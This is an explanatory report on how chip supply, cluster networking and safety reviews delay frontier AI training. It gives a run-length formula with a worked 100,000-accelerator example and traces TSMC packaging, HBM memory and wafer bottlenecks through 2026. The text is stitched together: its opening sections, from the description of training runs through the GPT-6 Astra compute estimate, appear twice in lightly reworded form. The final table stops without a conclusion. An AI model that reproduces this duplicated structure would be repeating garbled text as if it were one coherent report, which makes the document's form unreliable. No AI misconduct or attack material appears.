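# How chip supply, network limits and security reviews delay AI training, and how to estimate the delay

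## What a training run needs and how its delay is measured

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers produce one through a training run, a single long computation in which tens or hundreds of thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Before the run, a developer needs the chips, a building with enough electricity, and a network that lets the chips exchange data. During and after the run, reviewers check whether the work can safely continue and whether the finished model is fit for release. Problems at any of these stages can delay the model. Depending on the stage, losing a month may delay the model by a full month, a few days, or not at all.

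### Accelerators, racks and clusters

The chips are accelerators, which perform many simple calculations at once. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, explains that accelerators have a large advantage over ordinary processors (CPUs) because most AI computation can run in parallel. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, and a chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP it could perform per second if it ran without interruption. Dean puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator of 2024, at 10^15 FLOP per second, and that of the later B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at 2.5×10^15. Because data centres contain different chips, analysts often convert chip counts into "H100-equivalents", with one B200 counting as 2.5.

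A frontier model does not fit on one accelerator. Two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) take up four terabytes at two bytes each, and training needs further memory for working data. Manufacturers therefore mount accelerators in racks, where short, very fast links form a scale-up network that lets dozens of chips share the work on one copy of a model. NVIDIA described racks of 72 GPUs in October 2026, when it announced an expansion of its business with the cloud company Oracle. The links matter more than the cabinet. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* describes a Meta design that spreads a group of 72 GPUs over two racks, and a successor that fits the same group into one.

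A scale-out network of switches, cables and optical links then joins the racks into a cluster. At 72 accelerators per rack, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has about 1,390 racks.

### What pretraining and reinforcement learning ask of the machines

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data, split into small pieces called tokens, to predict each token from those before it. At every step, the accelerators process different portions of the data and then combine their results so that all copies of the model change in the same way. No accelerator can continue until this exchange, called a collective operation, has finished. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026), describing Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio, notes that one machine that responds slowly can delay the others. Pretraining therefore needs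 sustained computation and a network that keeps the whole cluster synchronized.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has different needs. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program. A grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts one token at a time. For this work, how fast a chip reads its memory (its memory bandwidth) can matter more than its peak arithmetic speed, and Dean switches to memory bandwidth when he estimates how fast models can run. Many attempts also involve tools. The model writes code, a CPU runs it, and the model continues from the result. NVIDIA warns that slow CPU work can leave GPUs waiting between calls to the model. It sells the CPUs it offers as the remedy, so its announcement is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size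 of the problem.

Companies mostly keep secret how much of a current model's training goes to each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship, credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how they compare. In 2025 Dean expected leading companies to shift computing from pretraining towards post-training, which includes RL. An estimate that covers only pretraining will therefore understate the time to a finished model by an amount outsiders cannot determine.

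### The length of a run

The time a run takes is the amount of arithmetic divided by the speed at which useful arithmetic gets done:

**T = C / (N × P × U × G)**

C is the run's total FLOP, N is the number of accelerators, and P is the peak speed of each. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the training program achieves while it runs. G is goodput, the share of elapsed time that produces progress the run keeps; failures and restarts lower it. T is in seconds, so dividing it by 86,400 gives days.

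For pretraining a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, there is a standard approximation for C: six FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six belong to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and then only that fraction enters the calculation.)

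Take a dense model of 2 trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (2×10^12) × (5×10^13) = 6×10^26 FLOP

Suppose the developer has 100,000 accelerators with a peak of 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second each, reaches 35% utilisation and loses nothing to failures, so that G = 1. The cluster then performs 7.9×10^19 useful FLOP per second, and the run takes about 7.6 million seconds, or 88 days. These are round numbers chosen for illustration and describe no actual model. They are convenient for seeing what a change in any one quantity does to the calendar:

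| Change to the example | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| None | 88 days |
| 90,000 accelerators | 98 days |
| Utilisation of 30% | 103 days |
| Utilisation of 40% | 77 days |
| Arithmetic at twice the peak speed, same utilisation | 44 days |

Losing a tenth of the accelerators makes the run a ninth longer, because the remaining nine tenths must do all the work. The last row covers number formats, which affect peak speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI, pointed out in a 2024 study of how far training could grow by 2030 that an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A peak speed is therefore hard to interpret without its format. The quantities in the table also affect one another, although the table treats them as independent. More accelerators mean more communication, which tends to lower utilisation, so doubling N will usually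 cut T by less than half.

Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B gives some confidence in the formula. According to the same Epoch AI study, the run used about 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, those chips could have performed about 10^26 FLOP in that time, so Meta got roughly 40% of the peak. If the 72 days include stoppages, that 40% is utilisation multiplied by goodput. Dean also assumes 40%. The 35% in the example is a little more cautious, which seems reasonable for a cluster six times as large as Meta's.

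Eighty-eight days is also an ordinary length for a training run. The Epoch AI study mentions speculation that GPT-4 took about 100 days, and it assumes two to nine months for the large runs of this decade.

### How the example compares with the runs and clusters of 2026

The largest training run on record is that of xAI's Grok 4, at approximately 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings. The example is a fifth larger. Larger runs may have gone unrecorded, because developers have largely stopped publishing the numbers needed to calculate C. The first model that Epoch AI estimates above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, released as recently as February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. On that trend, a leading run one year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5×10^27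 FLOP, four times the example. Individual models can depart from the trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Outsiders have little information from which to estimate the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told reporters that it was the company's largest run and used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed the number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but declined to discuss the model's architecture. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, lists its size and parameter count as undisclosed. The formula can still give a range for the total. With 100,000 chips at Dean's speed for a B200 and 40% utilisation, a two-month run comes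 to about 5×10^26 FLOP and a nine-month run to about 2.3×10^27. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double either figure. The example lies near the bottom of this range, and I would conclude only that the two are of broadly similar scale.

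## What a training run needs and how its delay is measured

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers produce one through a training run, a single long computation in which tens or hundreds of thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Before the run, a developer needs the chips, a building with enough electricity, and a network that lets the chips exchange data. During and after the run, reviewers check whether the work can safely continue and whether the finished model is fit for release. A month lost at any of these points may delay the model by a full month, a few days, or not at all, depending on where the problem occurs.

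### Accelerators, racks and clusters

The chips are accelerators, which perform many simple calculations at once. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, explains that accelerators have a large advantage over ordinary processors (CPUs) because most AI computation can be done in parallel. One arithmetic operation on real numbers counts as one FLOP, and a chip's peak speed is the number of FLOP it could perform per second if nothing slowed it down. Dean puts the peak of Nvidia's H100, the standard accelerator of 2024, at 10^15 FLOP per second, and that of the later B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at 2.5×10^15. Since data centres contain different chips, analysts often convert their capacity to "H100-equivalents", with one B200 counting as 2.5.

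A frontier model does not fit on one accelerator. Two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) take up four terabytes at two bytes each, before counting the working data that training needs. Manufacturers therefore mount accelerators in racks and connect them with short, very fast links. These links form a scale-up network, which lets dozens of chips share the work on one copy of a model. NVIDIA described racks of 72 GPUs in October 2026, when it announced an expansion of its business with the cloud company Oracle. The links matter more than the cabinet. According to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, one of Meta's designs spreads a group of 72 GPUs over two racks, and its successor fits the same group into one.

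A scale-out network of switches, cables and optical links joins the racks into a cluster. At 72 accelerators per rack, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has about 1,390 racks.

### What pretraining and reinforcement learning ask of the machines

Training usually begins with pretraining. The model receives enormous amounts of text and other data, split into small pieces called tokens, and learns to predict each token from those before it. At every step, the accelerators process different portions of the data and then combine their results so that all copies of the model change in the same way. No accelerator can continue until this exchange, called a collective operation, has finished. Exame's *Com nome de titã grego, supercomputador da Meta* (2026), which describes Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio, notes that one machine slow to respond can hold up the others. Pretraining therefore needs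 sustained computation and a network that keeps the whole cluster synchronized.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has different requirements. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts one token at a time, and for this the speed at which a chip reads its memory can matter more than its peak arithmetic speed. Dean switches to memory bandwidth when he estimates how fast models can run. In many attempts the model also uses tools, for example by writing code that a CPU runs before the model continues from the result. NVIDIA warns that slow CPU work can leave GPUs idle between calls to the model. NVIDIA sells the CPUs it recommends as the remedy, so its announcement is better evidence of how the delay arises than of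 how large it is.

Companies mostly keep secret how much of a current model's training goes to each stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, credits large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how they compare. In 2025 Dean expected leading companies to shift computing from pretraining towards post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. An estimate that covers only pretraining will therefore understate the time needed to finish a model, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

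### The length of a run

The time a run takes is the amount of arithmetic divided by the speed at which useful arithmetic gets done:

**T = C / (N × P × U × G)**

C is the run's total FLOP, N is the number of accelerators, and P is the peak speed of each. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the training program achieves while running. G is goodput, the share of elapsed time that yields lasting progress; failures and restarts lower it. T is in seconds, and dividing by 86,400 converts it to days.

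For pretraining a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, there is a standard approximation for C: six FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six belong to the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and then only that fraction enters the calculation.)

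Take a dense model of 2 trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (2×10^12) × (5×10^13) = 6×10^26 FLOP

Suppose the developer has 100,000 accelerators with a peak of 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second each, reaches 35% utilisation and loses nothing to failures, so that G = 1. The cluster then performs 7.9×10^19 useful FLOP per second, and the run takes about 7.6 million seconds, or 88 days. These are round, illustrative numbers and describe no actual model. They make it easy to see what a change in any one quantity does to the calendar:

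| Change to the example | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| None | 88 days |
| 90,000 accelerators | 98 days |
| Utilisation of 30% | 103 days |
| Utilisation of 40% | 77 days |
| Arithmetic at twice the peak speed, same utilisation | 44 days |

Losing a tenth of the accelerators makes the run a ninth longer, because the remaining nine tenths must do all the work. The last row concerns number formats. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, according to a 2024 study of how far training could grow by 2030 from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI. A peak speed therefore means little unless its number format is known. The table treats the quantities as independent, but in practice more accelerators mean more communication, which tends to lower utilisation, so doubling N will usually cut T by less than half.

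Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B gives the formula some support. The run used about 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, according to the same study. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, those chips could have performed about 10^26 FLOP in that time, so Meta got roughly 40% of the peak. If the 72 days include stoppages, that 40% is utilisation multiplied by goodput. Dean also assumes 40%. The 35% in the example is a little more cautious, which seems reasonable for a cluster six times as large as Meta's.

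Eighty-eight days is also an ordinary length for a training run. The 2024 study mentions speculation that GPT-4 took about 100 days, and assumes that large runs this decade will take two to nine months.

### How the example compares with the runs and clusters of 2026

The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at approximately 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's summary of its findings. The example is a fifth larger. Developers of closed models rarely publish the numbers needed to calculate C, so larger runs may have gone unreported. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at over 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. On that trend, a leading run one year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5×10^27 FLOP, roughly four times the example.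 Individual models can depart from the trend, and Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

Little public information is available for estimating the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the run was its largest and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the same number in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but declined to discuss the model's architecture. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, lists the model's size as undisclosed. The formula can still give a range for the total. With 100,000 chips at Dean's speed for a B200 and 40% utilisation, a two-month run would use about 5×10^26 FLOP and a nine-month run about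 2.3×10^27. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double either figure. The example lies near the bottom of this range.

The GPU count has some independent support. Epoch AI's table of site capacities lists about 250,000 H100-equivalents at the Texas site, in Abilene, at the start of 2026 and 510,000 from late May, which would be roughly 100,000 and 200,000 B200s. The Next Web (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as promising another 400,000 GPUs.

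Which site is now the largest depends on whether sites are compared by power capacity or computing power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site of Anthropic and Amazon first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and Abilene at 824. About 80% of the time, such an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's lead of about a tenth over Colossus 2 is too small to establish which site is larger. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing power, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of November, according to the Russian article *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026), which also draws on Epoch AI's data. The computing-power record has doubled every seven months since August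 2024. The example's cluster amounts to 225,000 H100-equivalents, close to the record of early 2025.

The example run would take 18 days if all of Colossus 2 worked on it at 35% utilisation. This figure is misleading because a site's chips do not necessarily form one cluster. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them, and a site may serve many users at once. The Chinese developer Z.ai reportedly has a one-gigawatt site, but *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes clusters of 10,000 chips and a site only partly in operation. At Prometheus, Meta is attempting something closer to a single machine by connecting the clusters in separate buildings with a further network layer. It has hundreds of thousands of GPUs there and plans for about a million. When estimating T, N should include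 only the accelerators that are assigned to the run and can exchange data quickly enough. For most closed models, nobody outside the company knows that number.

### From the chip order to the release

The formula leaves out the steps before and after the run. Well before the run, the developer or its cloud provider orders accelerators, and the chipmaker and its suppliers produce them. Meanwhile, a builder prepares the site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the 2024 study allowed three to five years where a developer needs new power stations. Technicians then install the racks, connect the network and test the whole system.

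*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the run that produces the named model as the last step of a long exploration, after experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data and the training of models that the company never releases. All of this work competes for accelerators, and a company cannot sensibly start the final run until the experiments have settled its design. The training environment may also have to pass a security review first. Pretraining, RL, the release review and the launch follow. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement.

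Each thing that the developer must order has a lead time, the time between ordering it and being able to use it. Much of the work happens in parallel, so the lead times can't simply be added together. The critical path, the chain of stages with no time to spare, sets the finishing date. Suppose the accelerators are due on 1 March and the building will have power on 1 May. The chips then have 61 days of slack. If they arrive six weeks late, the run still starts on the planned day. If they arrive ten weeks late, the run starts nine days late, and the chips are now on the critical path. Each further day of waiting for them delays the run by another day, even if the power supply is also slightly late.

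### Three kinds of delay

**A later start** pushes back the whole run without changing its length. Late chips, late power or an unfinished review can cause it. If the wait brings better hardware, the finish is delayed by less than the start. Dean projected 6×10^15 FLOP per second for Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. With the same number of Rubin chips at the same utilisation, the example would take 33 days instead of 88, so a developer could start up to 55 days late and still finish on time.

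Epoch AI has modelled this trade-off in general form. Suppose a fixed budget buys computing speed that grows exponentially at rate g with the date of purchase, and the model must be ready by a deadline. Starting L years before the deadline then yields total computation proportional to L × e^(−gL), because an earlier start gives the run more time but slower chips. The total is greatest at L = 1/g, which is about 3.55 years using Epoch AI's estimate of 0.281 a year for hardware. Nobody trains for that long, and the calculation leaves out improvements in algorithms, which increase the benefit of waiting and shorten the best run. According to the 2024 study, this makes runs of more than a year unlikely. The calculation is useful as an upper limit on how long a run makes sense, but it doesn't guarantee that the better chips will arrive on the promised day.

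**A slower run** starts on time but takes longer than planned, because N, P, U or G turns out lower than the developer assumed. In the table above, a fall in utilisation from 35% to 30% adds about 15 days to the example run. A halt partway through a run also delays the finish, even if the cluster works perfectly before and after it.

**Holding back a finished model** does not lengthen its training. Brockman recalls that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI launched it the following March, after what he calls a six-month delay. Safety work does not account for all of that time, because OpenAI spent part of it on ChatGPT, which it launched with an older model to test its systems for serving the public. The connection to safety is clearer with Astra. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add tests after finding that the model's hacking ability might reach the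 "critical" level of OpenAI's own safety framework. The developer can keep working while the public waits. OpenAI had already used Astra before the launch to find weaknesses in its own systems, and a cluster that has finished one run can begin another.

A developer that is short of time sometimes reduces C to keep its release date, so release dates alone don't show the shortage. In Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5, more training would have taken longer, and OpenAI probably decided against it because of pressure from competitors.

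## Ordering the chips early enough

An accelerator takes months to make, but getting a place in the factories' production schedule can take years, because very few companies make the most advanced parts and they have already promised much of their output. The earliest date for a training run therefore depends partly on orders that the developer or its chip supplier placed long before anyone planned the run.

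*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that electricity was the most common limit on new computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production became the tightest limit in 2026. Much of its evidence is statements by executives who buy or sell chips, and CNAS uses the shortage to argue against exporting chips to China. Rental prices are more independent evidence. Computing normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive, yet renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. One index of B200 rents rose from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to over $5.04 in mid-March.

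### From the delivered rack back to the design

Working backwards from delivery gives the latest possible date for each step. After delivery, the racks still have to be put into service. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers took about a month to do this with Vera Rubin systems and about twice as long with Grace Blackwell systems (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

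Before delivery, a contract manufacturer such as Foxconn assembles the racks from accelerators, CPUs, circuit boards and networking parts. It needs every part to complete a rack, so a missing circuit board can leave finished accelerators in a warehouse.

Each accelerator must pass electrical tests before assembly. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, an October 2026 article based on supply-chain reports, says a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as its predecessor, Hopper (the H100's generation), and that Rubin could take as much as seven times as long as Hopper. The article doesn't give the times in hours. The increase matters mainly because a machine that spends seven times as long on each chip tests a seventh as many per day.

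The step before testing is advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, places the logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Both sit on an interposer, a thin layer of densely wired silicon, and the interposer sits on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board. TSMC calls this process CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". It can't finish a package until the dies, memory and substrate have all arrived. Clubic's *TSMC lance une course contre la montre* (2026) reports that in April 2026 TSMC was still flying every chip from its Phoenix factory to Taiwan for packaging.

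Three companies make HBM, SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They make the memory dies on their own wafers and stack them vertically while TSMC makes the logic dies, so memory is on the critical path only if it finishes last. HBM isn't interchangeable between accelerators, and a supplier must have its product certified for a particular accelerator generation. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* (2026), a consultancy's research note, argues that a memory maker that misses certification usually has to wait for the next generation.

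The logic dies begin as blank silicon discs called wafers. TSMC builds up the circuits in layers, using machines that print patterns with light, and then cuts the wafer into dies. The chip designer must finish the design before this can start. Designers finalise most chips one to three years in advance, according to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). They design for one manufacturer's process and cannot quickly switch to another. A developer that commissions its own chip has to allow for this lead time, which it could avoid by buying an existing Nvidia chip.

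Manufacturers seldom publish how long an order spends in the fab (the wafer factory), in packaging or in rack assembly, so a planner can begin with round assumptions and replace them with the supplier's schedule later. For example, the wafers might take four months, packaging and testing two, and rack assembly one. On these assumptions, delivery on 1 March requires wafer processing to begin by 1 August, packaging by 1 December, when the HBM must also be ready, and rack assembly by 1 February. The order therefore needs a place on TSMC's production line seven months before delivery, which is a manageable wait if a place is available.

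### Why new capacity takes years

If the lines are full, the buyer must wait for someone to build more of them or persuade another customer to give up a place. The time needed to build depends on which part is short:

| Missing capacity | Time to add it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for chip production | up to 8 months from the order, formerly 3 to 6 | Tom's Hardware |
| Interposers from GlobalFoundries | 15 to 20 months from the October 2026 contract to the start of the production ramp | Tom's Hardware |
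| Substrates from Kinsus, at an existing site | 7 to 13 months to first production, 20 to 22 to full capacity | NVIDIA |
| A new fab for logic wafers | 2 to 4 years, sometimes longer | CNAS |
| TSMC's packaging plants in Arizona | no production expected before 2030 | Clubic |

The substrate dates come from NVIDIA (2026), which announced in November that the Taiwanese manufacturer Kinsus would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Although the expansion is at an existing site, its full benefit will not arrive until the third quarter of 2028.

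Packaging lines have grown fastest. TSMC's monthly CoWoS packaging output rose from about 35,000 wafers at the end of 2024 to between 75,000 and 80,000 a year later, according to Clubic. Logic and memory fabs take longer to build because they need clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, partly because new plants take time to build.

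Money shortens these times only up to a point. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, told an industry conference in September that the company was building 13 fabs in Taiwan and another five or six abroad, up from four or five at a time in the past. (These counts come from UDN's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026); a second report of the same talk, UDN's *AI需求半年翻近倍 台積電侯永清：建廠速度提升5倍仍追不上*, gives 17 for Taiwan.) Hou said that TSMC still could not meet demand. Construction workers are scarce in both Taiwan and Arizona, and toolmakers cannot double their output in half a year.

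Accelerators from a new fab take seven months to produce, in addition to the time needed to build the fab. If a developer discovers a shortage at the end of 2026 and construction of a fab begins then, its accelerators would arrive between mid-2029 and mid-2031. A training run in 2027 or 2028 therefore depends on capacity that already exists or is nearly complete.

### Reservations, prepayments and contracts of several years

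Buyers therefore commit to purchases before they know exactly what they will need. A capacity reservation entitles the buyer to part of a factory's future output. With a prepayment, the buyer pays before delivery, and the manufacturer can spend the money on buildings and tools. A long-term supply agreement fixes quantities for several years and usually includes a rule for setting the price. One contract can include all three.

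*Broadcom sounds the alarm* (Jacobs, 2026) reported that some customers now make commitments of three to four years to secure production, and that Samsung was working towards contracts of three to five years with its major clients. Broadcom designs AI chips, including Google's TPUs, for other companies and has TSMC make them.

SK hynix has disclosed the most about its agreements. By October 2026 it had signed agreements of up to five years with 14 large customers, four more than in the previous quarter. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), these agreements cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also described its memory as "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that claim counts purchases that customers were still negotiating. A good deal of the output is not yet under contract, although a new customer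 would have to compete for it with those already negotiating. 권 and 박's *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (2026) adds that the price follows the market within an agreed range, and that customers pay deposits to ensure that they place the orders they have planned.

The developer that trains a model usually signs none of these contracts. It buys accelerators from Nvidia or rents them from a cloud company, and relies on the supplier to have reserved the parts. Nvidia's obligations to its own suppliers were $390 billion in late October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. Nvidia expects to meet $69 billion of these obligations by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the year after that, and $26 billion later, according to Tom's Hardware. More than four fifths of the total is therefore due after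 January 2027. Memory makes up much of the total. In August, when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported the memory commitments, they were more than half of all Nvidia's supply obligations. For packaging, Nvidia agreed to a deal worth almost $3 billion with the American company Amkor and planned to invest billions at SPIL in Taiwan, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026).

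Prepayment moves part of the risk of an idle factory from the manufacturer to the buyer. In return, the buyer gets an earlier place in the queue and sometimes a better price. Nvidia has said that it could offer suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand. Some of SK hynix's customers have reportedly offered to fund whole production lines and their lithography machines. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the current quarter because it is honouring the prices in existing purchase orders while its own costs rise. New orders will cost more.

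Money offered late may buy nothing. CNAS reports that customers have booked TSMC's capacity for 2 nm chips, its newest generation, through 2028. They have also taken all the capacity of a planned fourth fab in Arizona on which TSMC had not yet broken ground. (Labels such as "2 nm" and "3 nm" name generations of manufacturing technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

### Finding the component that sets the pace

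An accelerator needs all its components, so the scarcest one determines how many a designer can build:

**accelerators per month = the smallest value of (supply × usable share ÷ number needed per accelerator), taken over all components**

Suppose a designer can get enough logic dies for 90,000 accelerators in one month, enough packaging for 70,000 and enough HBM for 60,000. It can finish only 60,000 accelerators. More packaging would not increase output, but 10% more HBM would add 6,000. Once the HBM supply has grown by a sixth, packaging becomes the limit and more HBM would not increase output. The limit can therefore move from one component to another within a few quarters, and different companies can face different limits at the same time.

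Outsiders rarely know these quantities for a single designer, but they can look at how much of the world's supply AI chips consume. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates this share for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together. These four used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. They took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025, and still took 80–85% after TSMC expanded capacity. They also consumed nearly all of the world's HBM in the second half of 2025.

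Makers of phones, PCs and networking chips used most of the advanced logic wafers, so an AI company could get some of their supply by paying more. For HBM there was hardly anyone left to outbid, and AI companies had to wait for new plants. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. HBM spending grew partly because chips carried more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice the 141 gigabytes on the earlier H200.

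Logic wafers have since become much scarcer, so the 11% is a poor guide to 2026. The AI chips of 2026, including Rubin and Google's newest TPUs, use TSMC's 3 nm process, and high-end phone and PC processors still use it too because they have not yet moved to 2 nm. CNAS reports that TSMC was using about 70% of its 3 nm capacity in early 2025 and close to 100% by the end of that year, at times postponing maintenance to run machines beyond their planned capacity. The research company SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take just under 60% of 3 nm production in 2026 and 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). AI companies can still take wafers from phone makers, but few will be left to take if AI's share reaches 86%. TrendForce expects new fabs to make 3 nm the second-largest process for TSMC and its competitors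 by 2027, which should ease the shortage.

Shortages of parts that Epoch AI's data leave out can also delay a cluster, even when those parts are a small fraction of its cost. In March 2026 Broadcom's Natarajan Ramachandran told reporters that lasers, which optical network links need, were in short supply even though several companies make them. Circuit boards had unexpectedly become scarce too, and suppliers in Taiwan and China were taking longer to deliver them. Optical parts and boards were still limiting Broadcom in December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

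### Whether memory is now scarcer than packaging

Epoch AI dates the change to 2025 and expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Most later evidence supports this. TechSoda's July note, citing TrendForce, puts the shortfall in CoWoS supply at about 20% early in 2026 and about 10% by the end of the year. SK hynix, in contrast, told investors in October that customers were asking for more than twice the HBM it could supply. Nvidia attributed the latest rise in its commitments mainly to memory.

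These numbers are hard to compare, because a customer can ask for more than it needs. Customers' changes to their own products are more convincing evidence. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that some are switching from 12-layer HBM stacks to 8-layer ones, and that SK hynix explains this as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply. The arithmetic supports that explanation. Twelve million memory dies make one million 12-layer stacks, enough for 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. In 8-layer stacks, the same dies would supply 187,500. Each accelerator has less memory, although newer dies that hold more data make up for some of the loss, and the buyer needs 50% more logic dies and packages to build the extra accelerators. The switch would make little sense unless memory were scarcer than both. SK hynix benefits from being seen as a supplier in high demand, but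 its customers have no such reason to accept less memory per accelerator.

Packaging is still short. TrendForce predicted in April that the severe shortage would begin to ease only slightly by 2027. In October, Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) relayed a report that TSMC planned to raise CoWoS prices by 10–20%. At that time, server CPUs and custom AI chips were competing with GPUs for the same packaging lines. Executives have named different bottlenecks. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, named his company's wafers in January, while Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, named memory in March. Based on the evidence up to early December 2026, memory has most likely replaced packaging as the tightest limit for most accelerators, with 3 nm wafers close behind. Individual companies may face a different limit. Google's production plans for 2026, for example,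 ran into a packaging shortage even though packaging was by then easing for the industry as a whole.

### How much of the world's output the example needs

Each of the 100,000 Blackwell accelerators in the example has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The calculation assumes that each die has the largest area a chipmaker can print in one step, which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026) gives as 858 square millimetres. A standard 300 mm wafer has the area of 82 such dies, but the curved edge wastes about a quarter of it, leaving room for about 60. The calculation assumes that 60% of these work.

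For packaging, it uses the largest interposer that TSMC was mass-producing in April 2026, which has 5.5 times the area of the largest die. A square interposer of that area would measure about 69 mm on each side, and nine would fit on a wafer in three rows of three. This interposer can carry twelve HBM stacks, more than Blackwell has, so the result probably overstates how much packaging is needed.

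| Component | Assumption | Needed for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 2 per accelerator | 200,000 |
| Logic wafers | 36 working dies per wafer | about 5,600 |
| Finished packages | 1 per accelerator | 100,000 |
| CoWoS wafers | 9 packages per wafer | about 11,100 |
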